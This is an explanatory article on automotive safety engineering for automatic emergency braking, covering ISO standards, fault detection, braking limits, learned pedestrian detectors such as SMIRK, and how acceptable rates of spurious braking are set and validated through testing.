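Even a small dependence between two sensors can make joint errors much more common. The radar and camera in the earlier example are each wrong in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, so they would both be wrong in one encounter in a million only if their errors were independent. ISO recommends accounting for any statistical dependence, for instance with a beta factor, which is the share of errors that affect both elements at once. If this share is 1 percent, joint errors rise to about 11 in a million encounters. A shared power supply or software from the same library could easily cause that much dependence.

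### Detecting a fault in time

A safety goal with a time limit also gives engineers a time budget. If a fault triggers braking, the car has to detect the fault, cancel the request and release the brake pressure within 340 milliseconds. Suppose the AEB unit sends a message every 20 milliseconds and the brake controller rejects the request after five corrupted messages, which takes 100 milliseconds. If the controller then needs 40 milliseconds to react and the pressure takes 150 milliseconds to fall, the braking lasts 290 milliseconds, which leaves a margin of 50 milliseconds.

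The bus study lists ways to find such faults, including a second processor that checks the main one, duplicate measurements, and checksums that reveal corrupted messages. It also calls for enough electrical power to keep the system running until it reaches its safe state.

Silent loss allows more time to detect the fault, because an emergency is unlikely to arise within minutes. The car can therefore run a self-test at each start and further checks during the drive. Some of these checks have to use real traffic. A radar can pass every electrical test while pointing 3 degrees to one side, but the car can find the error by comparing its own path with the radar's view of parked cars and signposts.

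The limiter needs self-tests too, because it may never act in the life of the car, so nobody would notice if it broke. Suppose it fails once in a million hours of driving. Without tests, the chance that it has failed reaches 0.5 percent after 5,000 hours. If the car tests it every hour, the chance of an undetected failure stays below about one in a million.

Finally, the car has to warn the driver when AEB is lost. A burnt-out warning lamp would leave the driver unaware of the loss, which is why cars usually light their warning lamps briefly at start-up. The lamp and its control software are therefore part of the silent-loss goal and need its grade. American law also requires cars to detect AEB malfunctions and warn the driver.

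### Override and release

Drivers need a way to stop AEB when they can see that it is wrong. According to Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual*, the brakes release if the driver presses the accelerator from below to above 90 percent during the braking. With a threshold this high, a driver thrown forward by the braking is unlikely to cancel it by accident, but a driver who presses the pedal halfway to keep moving will not stop the braking.

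An override is too slow to replace the other measures. In the ISO example, the car loses about 29 km/h in the 1.2 seconds a driver takes to react, which is more than half the speed loss the limit allows. The override is more useful against prolonged braking, for instance when the car has stopped at a junction and AEB does not release the brakes.

The Tesla manual also states that AEB stops braking when it no longer detects the vehicle, motorcycle, bicycle or pedestrian ahead. This shortens spurious braking, but it can also interrupt necessary braking if a sensor briefly loses sight of a real pedestrian. Engineers can prevent these interruptions by making AEB keep braking for 300 milliseconds after it loses the object. But every false obstacle then causes at least 300 milliseconds of braking, which uses up nearly all of the 340 milliseconds.

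Drivers can also switch the system off beforehand. In this Tesla, AEB comes back on at the next start, so a driver who turns it off once in annoyance goes without it only for that drive.

### When switching off is safe

If AEB detects a fault in itself, its usual safe state is off, with a warning to the driver. This returns the car to roughly the unassisted baseline, because the driver is already steering, braking and watching the road.

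If a fault appears while AEB is braking for a stopped lorry, switching the system off abruptly removes the help when the driver needs it most. ISO mentions ending the function gradually or keeping it running with reduced performance as gentler options. A gradual release is less suitable when the fault itself is causing the braking.

A self-driving car can't use the same safe state, because switching off leaves nobody to brake. Some automated vehicles use AEB as the backup for their main driving software, so turning AEB off removes the last protection. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that stopping can also be unsafe, for example in the fast lane of a motorway. The hard-shoulder vehicle could use a standstill as its safe state only because it moved slowly in a restricted area. Nolte and colleagues consider it difficult to define a safe state for every scenario once a vehicle has a wider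 range of functions.

Supervised automation falls in between. If a radar that serves both AEB and adaptive cruise control fails, the car should get the driver's attention with more than a small lamp before the cruise control disengages.

### What the limits cost

Every limit on spurious braking also applies to justified braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h towards a stopped car and the driver does not react. AEB starts braking 34 metres away, just far enough to stop if braking builds up gradually to 0.9 g, as in the ISO example. The next table shows what happens with different limits, assuming the brakes release at once when a limit ends the braking.

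| Limit on AEB | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.9 g only | No impact |
| 0.9 g, with at most 50 km/h taken off | 30 km/h |
| 4 m/s², with no limit on the speed taken off | 56 km/h |
| 0.9 g, with a timer that stops all braking after 340 ms | 77 km/h |

The 50 km/h limit is a reasonable compromise. With it, a car that could have stopped from 80 km/h crashes at 30 km/h instead, but with only 14 percent of its original kinetic energy. Weaker or very short braking protects the driver behind better, but loses much more of the benefit in a real emergency. AEB could make up for weaker braking by starting earlier, but it would then brake spuriously more often.

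How much the limit reduces AEB's benefit also depends on when AEB recognises the danger. If it starts braking less than 30 metres from the obstacle, the 50 km/h limit makes no difference, because the car reaches the obstacle before losing that much speed. As sensors improve and AEB can safely brake sooner, the limit leads to more crashes that AEB could otherwise have avoided.

Switching AEB off above 80 km/h prevents spurious braking at motorway speeds, but it also removes protection where crashes are most severe. In the ISO example, a car travelling at 100 km/h hits the obstacle at that speed, whereas with the 50 km/h limit alone, AEB could have slowed it to 50 km/h.

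Limits can vary with the situation. ISO gives the example of a system that continues on radar and other sensors, with restricted authority, when reflected sunlight blinds its camera. An AEB designed this way might brake fully when the radar and camera agree, and only gently when it has to rely on one of them. This sacrifices less braking than applying the stricter limit everywhere, but the limiter then depends on a signal about which sensors agree, and that signal needs a suitable ASIL too.

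Production cars have had limits like those in the example. According to an older Tesla Model 3 manual, AEB operating at 56 km/h or above releases the brakes after cutting the speed by 50 km/h, for example from 90 to 40 km/h. An older edition of *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a chapter in Tesla's Model S manual, gives a reduction of 40 km/h, while a newer edition describes the reduction as depending on many factors, including driving speed and the environment. Not Tesla App's *Tesla's Automatic Emergency Braking now works in reverse and at higher speeds* (2023) reports that AEB's top operating speed rose from 90 to 124 mph (145 to 200 km/h).

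A manufacturer that widens these limits can prevent more severe crashes, but it has to grade spurious braking again for the new speeds and speed reductions, because the old limits no longer justify a lower grade. Perception may then have to meet a higher ASIL.

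## Wrong braking decisions when nothing is broken

Most spurious and missed braking probably comes from cars in which nothing is broken, whatever the ASIL of their AEB. At an average of 50 km/h, the hardware limit for ASIL B and C allows one dangerous failure every 500 million kilometres. If AEB also misreads the road and brakes unnecessarily once every 100,000 kilometres, misreadings cause 5,000 times as much spurious braking as hardware failures. The 100,000-kilometre figure is an assumption, and the comparison leaves out programming errors, for which ISO 26262 sets no rate. But the disengagement figures that Hanselaar and colleagues cite suggest the same conclusion.

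### Why a misread scene gets no ASIL

An ASIL sets how much effort engineers put into preventing and detecting faults, but a car can misread a metal plate without any fault. The risk depends on how often the car encounters such plates, how often it brakes for them and whether anyone gets hurt. ISO 21448 therefore assigns no ASIL to these events.

The standard still uses severity and controllability, but to decide whether a behaviour needs further analysis. Under its 2019 forerunner, engineers can accept a behaviour if it injures nobody (S0) or if people can generally control it (C0). Otherwise they have to look for the triggering conditions and compare the resulting risk with a target. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe the same step in the 2022 edition. Engineers account for exposure when they set the target, since unwanted braking causes a rear-end crash only if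 another vehicle is following.

Spurious braking on a motorway clearly meets neither condition for acceptance, so an assessor's choice between S1 and S3 does not affect the result at this step.

Missed braking needs to be rated with more care. If an assessor rates it C0 because the driver should be braking anyway, the analysis ends and nobody has to find out why AEB overlooks certain pedestrians. ISO allows assessors to assume that the people involved react late or not at all, so they have good grounds for a higher rating.

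### The manhole cover and the drinks can

ISO illustrates the process with an AEB system that relies on a single radar. The car is on a busy suburban road, where unwanted emergency braking could cause a rear-end collision.

The triggering conditions include tunnels, manhole covers and drinks cans, which can all return an echo that the software misclassifies as an obstacle. In the same document, ISO models AEB as a system that brakes when an object is probably there, a collision with it is probable, and little time remains. A manhole cover in the middle of the lane can easily meet all three conditions, because it is there and the car is about to reach it. The error is about whether the car can drive over the cover, so a clearer echo would only increase the system's confidence in the detection.

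In the example, engineers judge the risk unacceptable and limit how long or how hard AEB can brake. They then test the known triggering conditions on a track, in simulation or on long drives, and repeat the tests for each new project. They eliminate all of the triggering conditions except a moving drinks can, which is presumably harder to dismiss than a manhole cover because it moves relative to the road.

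The engineers accept spurious braking for a can because they assume a car will very rarely have one moving in front of it. This is plausible, but the example gives no figure, and even very rare events can produce many cases across a large fleet. A million cars each driving 15,000 kilometres a year cover 15 billion kilometres. If each car brakes for a can once every 10 million kilometres, the fleet will have 1,500 spurious interventions a year, though the braking limit should keep most of them from causing serious harm.

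A low average is also not enough. ISO adds that no situation may be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle, giving the example of a structure that always makes AEB brake excessively. Suppose a metal bridge has this effect. Few cars in the fleet ever cross it, but a commuter who crosses it twice each workday would experience about 500 spurious interventions a year.

Engineers can find triggering conditions by starting from a known sensor weakness and looking for situations that expose it, or by starting from a situation and looking for weaknesses. Some towns paint a three-dimensional picture of a child on the road to slow drivers down, and a camera system can also mistake the picture for a real child. Software can detect the trick by checking how the image changes as the car approaches, because a flat picture shifts differently from a solid body. In another of ISO's examples,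 the software recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian but discards the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. This kind of plausibility check can prevent spurious braking, but here it causes a missed intervention.

### SMIRK, a system that learned to recognise pedestrians

Finding weaknesses is harder when software has learned from examples, because it contains no written description of a pedestrian for engineers to check. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned component, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

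SMIRK is an open-source AEB system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. It is meant to work only on a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. Even for conditions this easy, the safety case needed 34 items of evidence under AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning.

Borg and colleagues rated both missed pedestrians and needless braking as serious. A missed pedestrian has very high severity because the pedestrian is likely to die, but controllability is high because the driver can brake. Needless braking, which they call ghost braking, can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. They did not publish severity or controllability classes, or an ASIL. They concluded that the learned component needed safety requirements against both failures, even though the driver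 can brake for a missed pedestrian.

The rating for ghost braking fits an ordinary road better than it fits SMIRK's own conditions, where there is no other traffic and so nobody behind to hit the car. The argument about controllability also leaves out the driver behind.

SMIRK decides whether to brake in several steps:

1. The radar finds an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds.
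2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. A second network checks whether the detected object resembles the images used in training.
4. A set of rules removes impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If nothing has ruled the pedestrian out, the car brakes as hard as it can.

Any of the first four steps can prevent braking, so an error in one of them is enough to miss a pedestrian.

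The second network is an autoencoder. One half compresses the part of the image around the object by about 97 percent, and the other half reconstructs it. The network reconstructs objects like those in its training images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. Borg and colleagues switched this check off for objects within 10 metres of the car, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

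### What the tests found

An independent team tested the software on images of three figures and two shapes that the developers had not used. The table compares the main requirements with the results, first for the pedestrian detector alone and then with the autoencoder added.

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
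| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met every requirement, but it did not meet the one in the last row. They originally required 99 percent of sequences to have no more than one miss, which allows 1 percent to fail, but they checked the results against a limit of 3 percent.

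The autoencoder cut false detections from 330 to 23 in about 158,000 images and rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining false detections were badly fitting boxes around distant children. Braking for a child would be correct, so not every false detection in an image test would lead to ghost braking.

However, the autoencoder, which was meant to stop the car from braking for strange objects, also made it less likely to brake for a person. It caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres of the car, or nine for each false detection it removed. Of these, 2,546 (92 percent) involved the only adult man in the test images, a construction worker. The developers had trained the system on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The autoencoder probably rejected the worker because no one in the training images was dressed like him.

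The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes, and repeated them with slightly different values. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. In the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, it still hit two pedestrians, who started only 15 and 20 metres ahead. It slowed from 40 to 11 km/h in one case and hardly slowed in the other.

These results support the claim about pedestrians in SMIRK's narrow conditions, but they provide little evidence about ghost braking. Even if the 26 runs with shapes were independent, a system that braked for 11 percent of such shapes would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 26. Cones and spheres are also poor substitutes for shadows, reflections and manhole covers. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator contains only what its programmers put there, so it is a weak source of things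 that the car should ignore.

### How many wrong images cause a wrong decision

A wrong braking decision on one camera image rarely causes a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is 33.3 metres from a stopped car, and AEB should start braking at 6 m/s², just enough to stop in time. The brakes can manage 8 m/s², which would stop the car in 25 metres, so AEB can start braking up to 8.3 metres, or 0.42 seconds, late. If the camera takes ten images a second, AEB can fail to brake for four images in a row and still stop the car by braking harder afterwards. If it fails to brake for five, the car hits the stopped car at about 19 km/h, even when braking at 8 m/s².

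AEB systems can also track objects from one image to the next. Suppose the tracker keeps an object for nine images after the last detection. Braking is then lost for five images only if the detector misses the stopped car in 9 + 5 = 14 images in a row. Later in the stop, a shorter lapse is enough to cause a collision, though at a lower speed.

The tracker also prolongs spurious braking, here by up to 0.9 seconds. Designers can make the tracker wait for several detections before it accepts a new object, but this delays braking for real objects.

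SMIRK has a rule that removes much of this tolerance. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object whatever later images show. A wrong rejection in one image can therefore make SMIRK miss a pedestrian.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima turned this reasoning into a general method with two parts. STEAM describes errors as sequences over time, and MoSAFE works out which sequences are dangerous. Their example is a speed control system that starts braking gently, at 1 m/s², from 54 km/h for a stationary vehicle. It aims to stop 5 metres short and can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. They calculated how long the braking could lapse in total before a crash became possible:

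| Total lapse in braking | Worst crash it could cause |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | S0, at up to 19 km/h |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | S1, at up to 28 km/h |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | S2, at up to 37 km/h |
| More than 3.57 s | S3, above 37 km/h |

A lapse can be continuous or split into several parts, and checking every combination would be impractical. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that a single lapse, at the worst moment, can always cause an impact at least as fast as several shorter ones with the same total length, so engineers only have to count the total time. This is cautious. In one of their examples, two lapses totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 22 km/h, which a single badly timed lapse of 2.39 seconds could also cause.

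AEB tolerates much less than this system does because it starts late and brakes hard, which leaves little braking in reserve. A designer can expect something closer to the 0.42 seconds in the earlier example.

### From a crash limit to a permitted error rate

SMIRK's requirements do not show how many pedestrians the car would hit. Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent figure from an example in AMLAS and adapted other figures from earlier research, then checked that they worked for SMIRK. They did not calculate the figures from crash severity.

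Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found the same gap in other safety cases. One template, for example, included a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and a claim that a detector recognises traffic lights in 87 percent of images, but it didn't explain how the detection rate affected the crash rate.

MoSAFE connects such figures by working backwards from the crash. Suppose a manufacturer accepts one S3 crash from missed braking per 100 million kilometres, and a car needs AEB to brake for a stopped vehicle once every 100,000 kilometres. AEB may then fail in at most 1 in 1,000 of these emergencies. Engineers then identify the braking lapses that would cause an S3 crash, the tracking errors that would cause those lapses, and the sequences of detection errors that would cause those tracking errors. From this they derive a limit on how often the detector may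 produce such a sequence.

Salay and colleagues also separate the conditions that affect perception, such as weather, and calculate a rate for each. Suppose 1 percent of emergencies happen in fog, where the detector produces a dangerous sequence 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent in clear weather. The overall rate is about 0.06 percent, which is within the limit of 1 in 1,000, but fog accounts for five-sixths of it, which a test in clear weather would miss.

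The result leaves out any dangerous sequence missing from the list it is based on. Salay and colleagues also assume that every other part of the car works as designed, so engineers have to account for faults in those parts separately.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works from the official class of a failure to an error rate per image. The paper considers an aircraft system that uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew if they are approaching a restricted area. The system can also brake, but Pai analyses only the warning.

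A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are already watching for signs. American aviation guidance allows one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and limits the sign detector to 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

The detector has time to examine 12 images of a sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It therefore misses the sign if the detector fails in 7 or more. If each image has an independent probability *p* of a miss, the probability of missing the sign is

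Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4 percent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent to leave a margin. At that rate, the system misses about 5 signs in 100,000. A detector that fails in one image out of ten can therefore be good enough for a demanding system, if the assumption of independence holds.

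The same calculation would work for missed braking in a car, but ISO 21448 has no table of permitted rates for each class of failure, so a manufacturer has to choose a figure and justify it. Pai also leaves false warnings, the equivalent of spurious braking in AEB, for future work.

In 2024, ISO published a document specifically about learned components, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Borg and colleagues had listed it as a future standard in 2022. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on topics such as training data, testing and monitoring after release. A manufacturer that follows it still has to work out which error rates its own braking system can tolerate.

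### When one error makes the next more likely

Misses in successive images of the same object are not independent, because whatever caused the first will often cause the second. A tenth of a second later, a pedestrian is wearing the same clothes, the sun is in the same place and any rain is still falling.

Correlation between misses can greatly increase the chance of a long run of them. Suppose a detector misses a stopped car in 10 percent of images. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses 14 particular images in a row is 0.1¹⁴, or 1 in 100 trillion. If instead the chance of missing an image is 90 percent whenever the detector missed the previous one, it can still miss 10 percent of images overall, but the chance of missing all 14 is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5 percent.

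Assuming that misses are independent can also make a very poor detector look acceptable. If AEB is allowed to fail in 1 in 1,000 emergencies and fails only when the detector misses 14 images in a row, a detector that misses 60 percent of images would pass under this assumption.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that engineers can still assume independence when they set requirements, as long as they don't assume it when they test whether the system meets them. This argument is only partly convincing, because in the worst case a detector sees some signs in all 12 images and others in none. It could then meet the requirement of 10 percent misses per image and still overlook 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit.

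The requirement for whole signs would catch this problem, and Pai says engineers have to test that requirement too, but testing it takes far more work. The system would have to detect about 15,000 signs in separate encounters, without missing any, to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than 2 in 10,000. Twelve images of one sign count as a single encounter. The same applies to AEB, so a manufacturer that reports millions of test images should also say how many different pedestrians, vehicles and places they show.

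Spurious braking has the same problem. Suppose a detector reports a false obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 images, and AEB brakes only after five reports in a row. If the errors were independent, five in a row would almost never happen. But a metal bridge may return the same false echo in every image and set off the brakes each time the car approaches. Waiting for more images removes the brief errors and leaves the persistent ones, which also cause the longest braking. For bridges that trigger a radar, ISO suggests collecting data on the bridges, driving over them repeatedly in different conditions and recreating the effect on a test track.

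## Setting and proving an acceptable rate of spurious braking

Engineers cannot remove every cause of spurious braking, so a manufacturer has to decide how often it may happen and then show that the car stays within that rate. ISO 21448 does not specify a maximum rate, but an annex to its 2019 predecessor shows how to calculate one from traffic statistics. The aim is to keep the risk of rear-end collisions for AEB users no higher than the risk they already accept in a car without it.

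### From one spurious event to a distance

The calculation starts with a single spurious intervention. Two cars are travelling at the same speed on a straight road, one behind the other. The AEB in the front car brakes for more than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need to, and the driver behind brakes in response.

Whether the cars collide depends on the gap and the second driver's reaction time. Both vary, so ISO uses a Monte Carlo simulation. Each of many runs draws a gap and a reaction time at random from known distributions, then calculates whether the cars collide and, if so, at what speed difference. The share of runs that end in a collision is the collision probability, *P*.

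A simplified version needs only three groups. Suppose AEB takes off 50 km/h, as in the earlier rear-end calculation at 80 km/h:

- In 82 percent of cases, no vehicle is close enough to be at risk.
- In 16 percent, a car is 1.0 seconds behind, and 20 percent of drivers take longer to react than the 1.4 seconds they have.
- In 2 percent, a car is 0.6 seconds behind, and 90 percent of drivers take longer than the 0.75 seconds they have.

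*P* is then 0.16 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.05. The closest followers are present in only 2 percent of cases but account for more than a third of the collisions, so engineers need good data on very short gaps.

ISO assumes that every spurious intervention follows the full braking profile, which overstates the danger of brief ones. It also assumes that AEB does not increase accidents of any other kind. This second assumption is reasonable for a car but not for a city bus, where passengers can fall.

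The next step is to find out how often rear-end collisions already happen. ISO suggests national statistics, such as those from NHTSA in the United States or BASt, the federal road research institute, in Germany. The average distance between spurious interventions must then be at least

distance = *P* × *C*ₐ × *N* × *K* / *A*

- *P* is the probability that a spurious intervention causes a rear-end collision.
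- *C*ₐ is an assurance factor, which lengthens the distance to allow for uncertainty.
- *N* is the number of cars on the road.
- *K* is the average distance that each car travels in a year.
- *A* is the number of rear-end collisions in a year.

The figures in this example are illustrative. A fleet of 30 million cars, each driven 12,000 km a year, covers 360 billion km a year. If it has 60,000 rear-end collisions a year, that is one every 6 million km. With a *C*ₐ of 1 and a *P* of 0.05, meaning that one spurious intervention in 20 causes a collision, the acceptable rate of spurious braking is one intervention every 300,000 km.

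This result depends heavily on which collisions engineers count. If the 60,000 are collisions with injuries but *P* includes every contact between bumpers, the target is stricter than it looks. If engineers count 300,000 collisions of all kinds instead, the same formula allows one spurious intervention every 60,000 km. Some of the collisions also happened after the driver in front braked for a good reason, which ISO mentions as one reason to raise *C*ₐ.

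ISO repeats the calculation for each speed limit because *P* and *A* both change with speed. *N* × *K* is still the distance driven at all speeds, so each result is also a distance in mixed driving.

### What the 2022 edition keeps

In ISO (2022), an acceptance criterion describes a tolerable risk, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. A validation target is a value that a manufacturer uses to argue that the car meets the criterion, such as the length of an endurance run without hazardous behaviour.

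*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) keeps the AEB example in a changed form. The supplier Continental funded the study. To set the target, engineers still divide the total distance driven in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. They should use a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, so that any error makes the target stricter. They can then apply a safety factor and a correction for collisions that followed justified braking by human drivers.

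The main difference is that the example, as Betschinske and colleagues present it, in effect sets *P* at 1, as if every spurious intervention caused a collision. It requires spurious braking itself to be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. With the illustrative figures, AEB may brake spuriously only once every 6 million km, which is 20 times stricter. A manufacturer that prefers the looser limit needs good evidence for its simulation of the drivers behind.

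The choice of an acceptable rate matters more under ISO 21448 than under ISO 26262 because ISO 21448 has no ASIL classification. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that ISO 21448's risk evaluation method can be seen as a step back from that classification. It also notes that ISO permits qualitative criteria but strongly promotes quantitative ones.

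### How far the car must drive

Suppose the limit is one spurious intervention per 300,000 km and a test fleet drives that distance without any. This proves little, because a system that only just met the limit would have a 37 percent chance of the same result.

ISO assumes that spurious interventions follow a Poisson distribution, which means that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If they occur once every *L* kilometres on average, the chance of seeing none in *D* kilometres is e^(−*D*/*L*). To show with confidence *α* that the average distance is at least *L*, the fleet must therefore drive

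*D* = −*L* ln(1 − *α*)

without a spurious intervention. For 95 percent confidence, *D* is 3.0 × *L*, or about 900,000 km. Driving 300,000 km gives only 63 percent.

If the fleet records one spurious intervention, engineers have to include the chance of seeing exactly one. They solve (1 + *m*)e^(−*m*) = 0.05, where *m* is *D*/*L*, and get 4.74. Further events lengthen the test again:

| Spurious interventions observed | Distance for 95 percent confidence |
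|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 million km |
| 1 | 1.42 million km |
| 2 | 1.89 million km |
| 3 | 2.33 million km |

ISO warns that after an event early in the test, finishing the test may take more driving than starting again from zero. In the table, an event after 100,000 km leaves the fleet with 1.32 million km to go, whereas a new test would take 900,000 km. Starting again is wrong unless engineers have fixed the cause, because a system that only just met the limit would have a 5 percent chance of passing each attempt and would probably pass at least once in 14 attempts.

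A good system can also fail a test that allows no spurious interventions. To have a 90 percent chance of driving 900,000 km without one, AEB must average 8.5 million km between spurious interventions, which is 28 times better than the limit. If the manufacturer decides beforehand to drive 1.42 million km and allow one spurious intervention, AEB needs to be only about nine times better than the limit for the same chance of passing.

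At an average of 50 km/h, 20 test cars driving eight hours a day would cover 900,000 km in less than four months. Under the stricter 2022 benchmark, they would have to cover 18 million km, which would take more than six years. ISO lets manufacturers replace some of this driving with simulation and with experience from similar systems. If two sensors fail independently, engineers may also be able to test each over a shorter distance. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of reducing road testing and concluded that none of the alternatives could fully replace it.

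### Deciding which braking was spurious

To apply these statistics, someone has to decide which interventions were spurious. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, find three meanings of "required" braking in the literature. Braking may be required because the driver would want it, the situation is dangerous by some objective measure, or a collision would otherwise happen.

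Suppose a pedestrian walks quickly towards the road and stops at the kerb just as AEB brakes. Many drivers would have wanted the car to brake, and the braking might also count as justified under a measure of danger. But judged by the outcome it was spurious, because the car would not have hit the pedestrian. In ISO's example, the criterion is what an attentive driver would perceive.

Manufacturers often have people review recordings and label each intervention. Labellers can disagree even when they use the same definition, because their experience and tolerance of risk differ. They may also not know which object AEB reacted to. If the system braked for an object that did not exist while a cyclist was nearby, a labeller could easily call the braking justified.

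Small labelling errors matter because spurious interventions are rare. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 justified interventions and 10 spurious ones. If labellers mark 1 percent of the justified interventions as spurious, the spurious count doubles to 20. If they instead mark half of the spurious ones as justified, the count falls to 5.

### Comparing a prediction with what happened

Betschinske and Peters tried to make the labels more consistent by using a rule they call the prediction divergence principle. AEB brakes because it predicts a collision, so a computer can check later whether the prediction was right. This check is difficult because the driver or AEB may have prevented the collision by braking.

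The rule therefore reconstructs what would have happened without braking. It moves the car along the path the driver took, but holds its acceleration at the value it had when AEB made the prediction, as if the driver had not noticed the danger. The other road user moves as it did in the recording. The intervention was justified if the two would have touched, and spurious otherwise.

Betschinske and Peters tested the rule on traffic filmed by drones. They ran a simple AEB system on the recorded movements of cars that had covered about 58,600 km in total, and it would have braked 358 times. In 108 of these cases, one of the road users left the recording too early, and another 46 had possible errors in the data. The rule classified 36 of the remaining 204 as justified and 168 as spurious. A production system should do much better, because they built this one to be easy to understand rather than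 to perform well.

Three people with a background in automotive engineering also labelled the events, and all three agreed in 73 percent of cases. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70, which is acceptable but not strong. On average, their ratings were closer to the rule's result than to each other's. They saw the events only as moving boxes from above, and a view from the driver's seat might have helped them agree.

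Betschinske and Peters wanted their rule to err only by counting justified braking as spurious, but it does not fully achieve this. In 21 of the 36 events that it classed as justified, at least one labeller was neutral or disagreed. In 18 of those 21, the driver could have avoided the collision by braking very slightly harder or accelerating slightly less, so emergency braking was hardly necessary. Betschinske and Peters suggest adding a measure of how serious the predicted collision was. Until that is added, they recommend using the rule to check human labellers' work rather than to replace them.

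In their data, the rate of interventions also varied greatly with the type of road. Before they removed the possible data errors, 169 of the interventions came from 602 km of driving at intersections, or one every 3.6 km. The system did not brake at all in almost 36,000 km on motorways. A manufacturer could therefore meet almost any distance target by testing mainly on motorways.

### A test on London buses

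Gong and Wang (2026) used a different rule on real buses in their master's thesis, *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, written at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo Buses. The thesis covers 20 city buses in London between December 2023 and May 2026. The AEB software recorded when it would have braked but did not apply the brakes.

They classified an intervention as spurious if it met either of two conditions:

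- The time to collision was longer than 1.4 seconds, or longer than a higher threshold at speeds above about 30 km/h.
- The driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds.

The study found 123 interventions in 3,160 recordings and classified 63 of them (51 percent) as spurious. Of those 63, 21 met only the first of the two conditions for being spurious, 21 met only the second, and 21 met both.

The condition that the driver did not brake would be a poor test of AEB that really brakes, because AEB should help inattentive drivers who do not brake. The condition makes more sense in silent operation. If neither the driver nor AEB brakes and the bus hits nothing, the braking AEB would have applied was probably unnecessary, unless the driver steered away.

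The other condition has a more serious weakness. In 60 cases the radar data showed no object ahead, so Gong and Wang could not calculate a time to collision. They still classified 43 of these as justified because the driver had braked, perhaps for a bus stop or a red light. If all 43 were spurious, the share classified as spurious would rise from 51 to 86 percent. If only cases with a long time to collision counted as spurious, it would fall to 34 percent. The result therefore depends more on the classification rule than on the number of buses.

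Gong and Wang also report that drivers were already braking in 93 percent of justified interventions and 29 percent of spurious ones. This difference cannot confirm their labels, because the driver's braking was part of the definition. Video could have helped to confirm them, but they had it for only one event. They had classified that event as justified, and the video did show a real danger. They call their labels candidates for expert review.

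The thesis gives no total distance, so nobody can compare its result with a limit such as one per 300,000 km.

### Silent operation in customers' cars

A manufacturer can do the same in cars it has already sold, if those cars have suitable sensors and can send back data. If 100,000 cars each travel 12,000 km a year, together they cover about 3.3 million km a day. They could complete the 900,000 km test in under seven hours and the 18 million km test in under six days.

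Software that runs silently cannot cause a rear-end collision, and customers drive on a far wider range of roads than test drivers. The recording also shows what happened without the new software's braking, which makes labelling easier. But if an older AEB system is active in the same car, it may brake first and hide what would have happened without braking.

Silent operation is much weaker for finding missed interventions. A car that saves data only when the software would have braked will save nothing when the software misses a pedestrian. Engineers need another trigger for saving data, such as hard braking by the driver or a crash. Silent operation also cannot show how drivers react to spurious braking or whether the brakes release in time.

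With so many kilometres, the main constraint becomes labelling activations rather than driving. A manufacturer could have staff review every activation from only the first 10 million km. If they found no more than 23 spurious interventions, the manufacturer could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the system meets a limit of one per 300,000 km.

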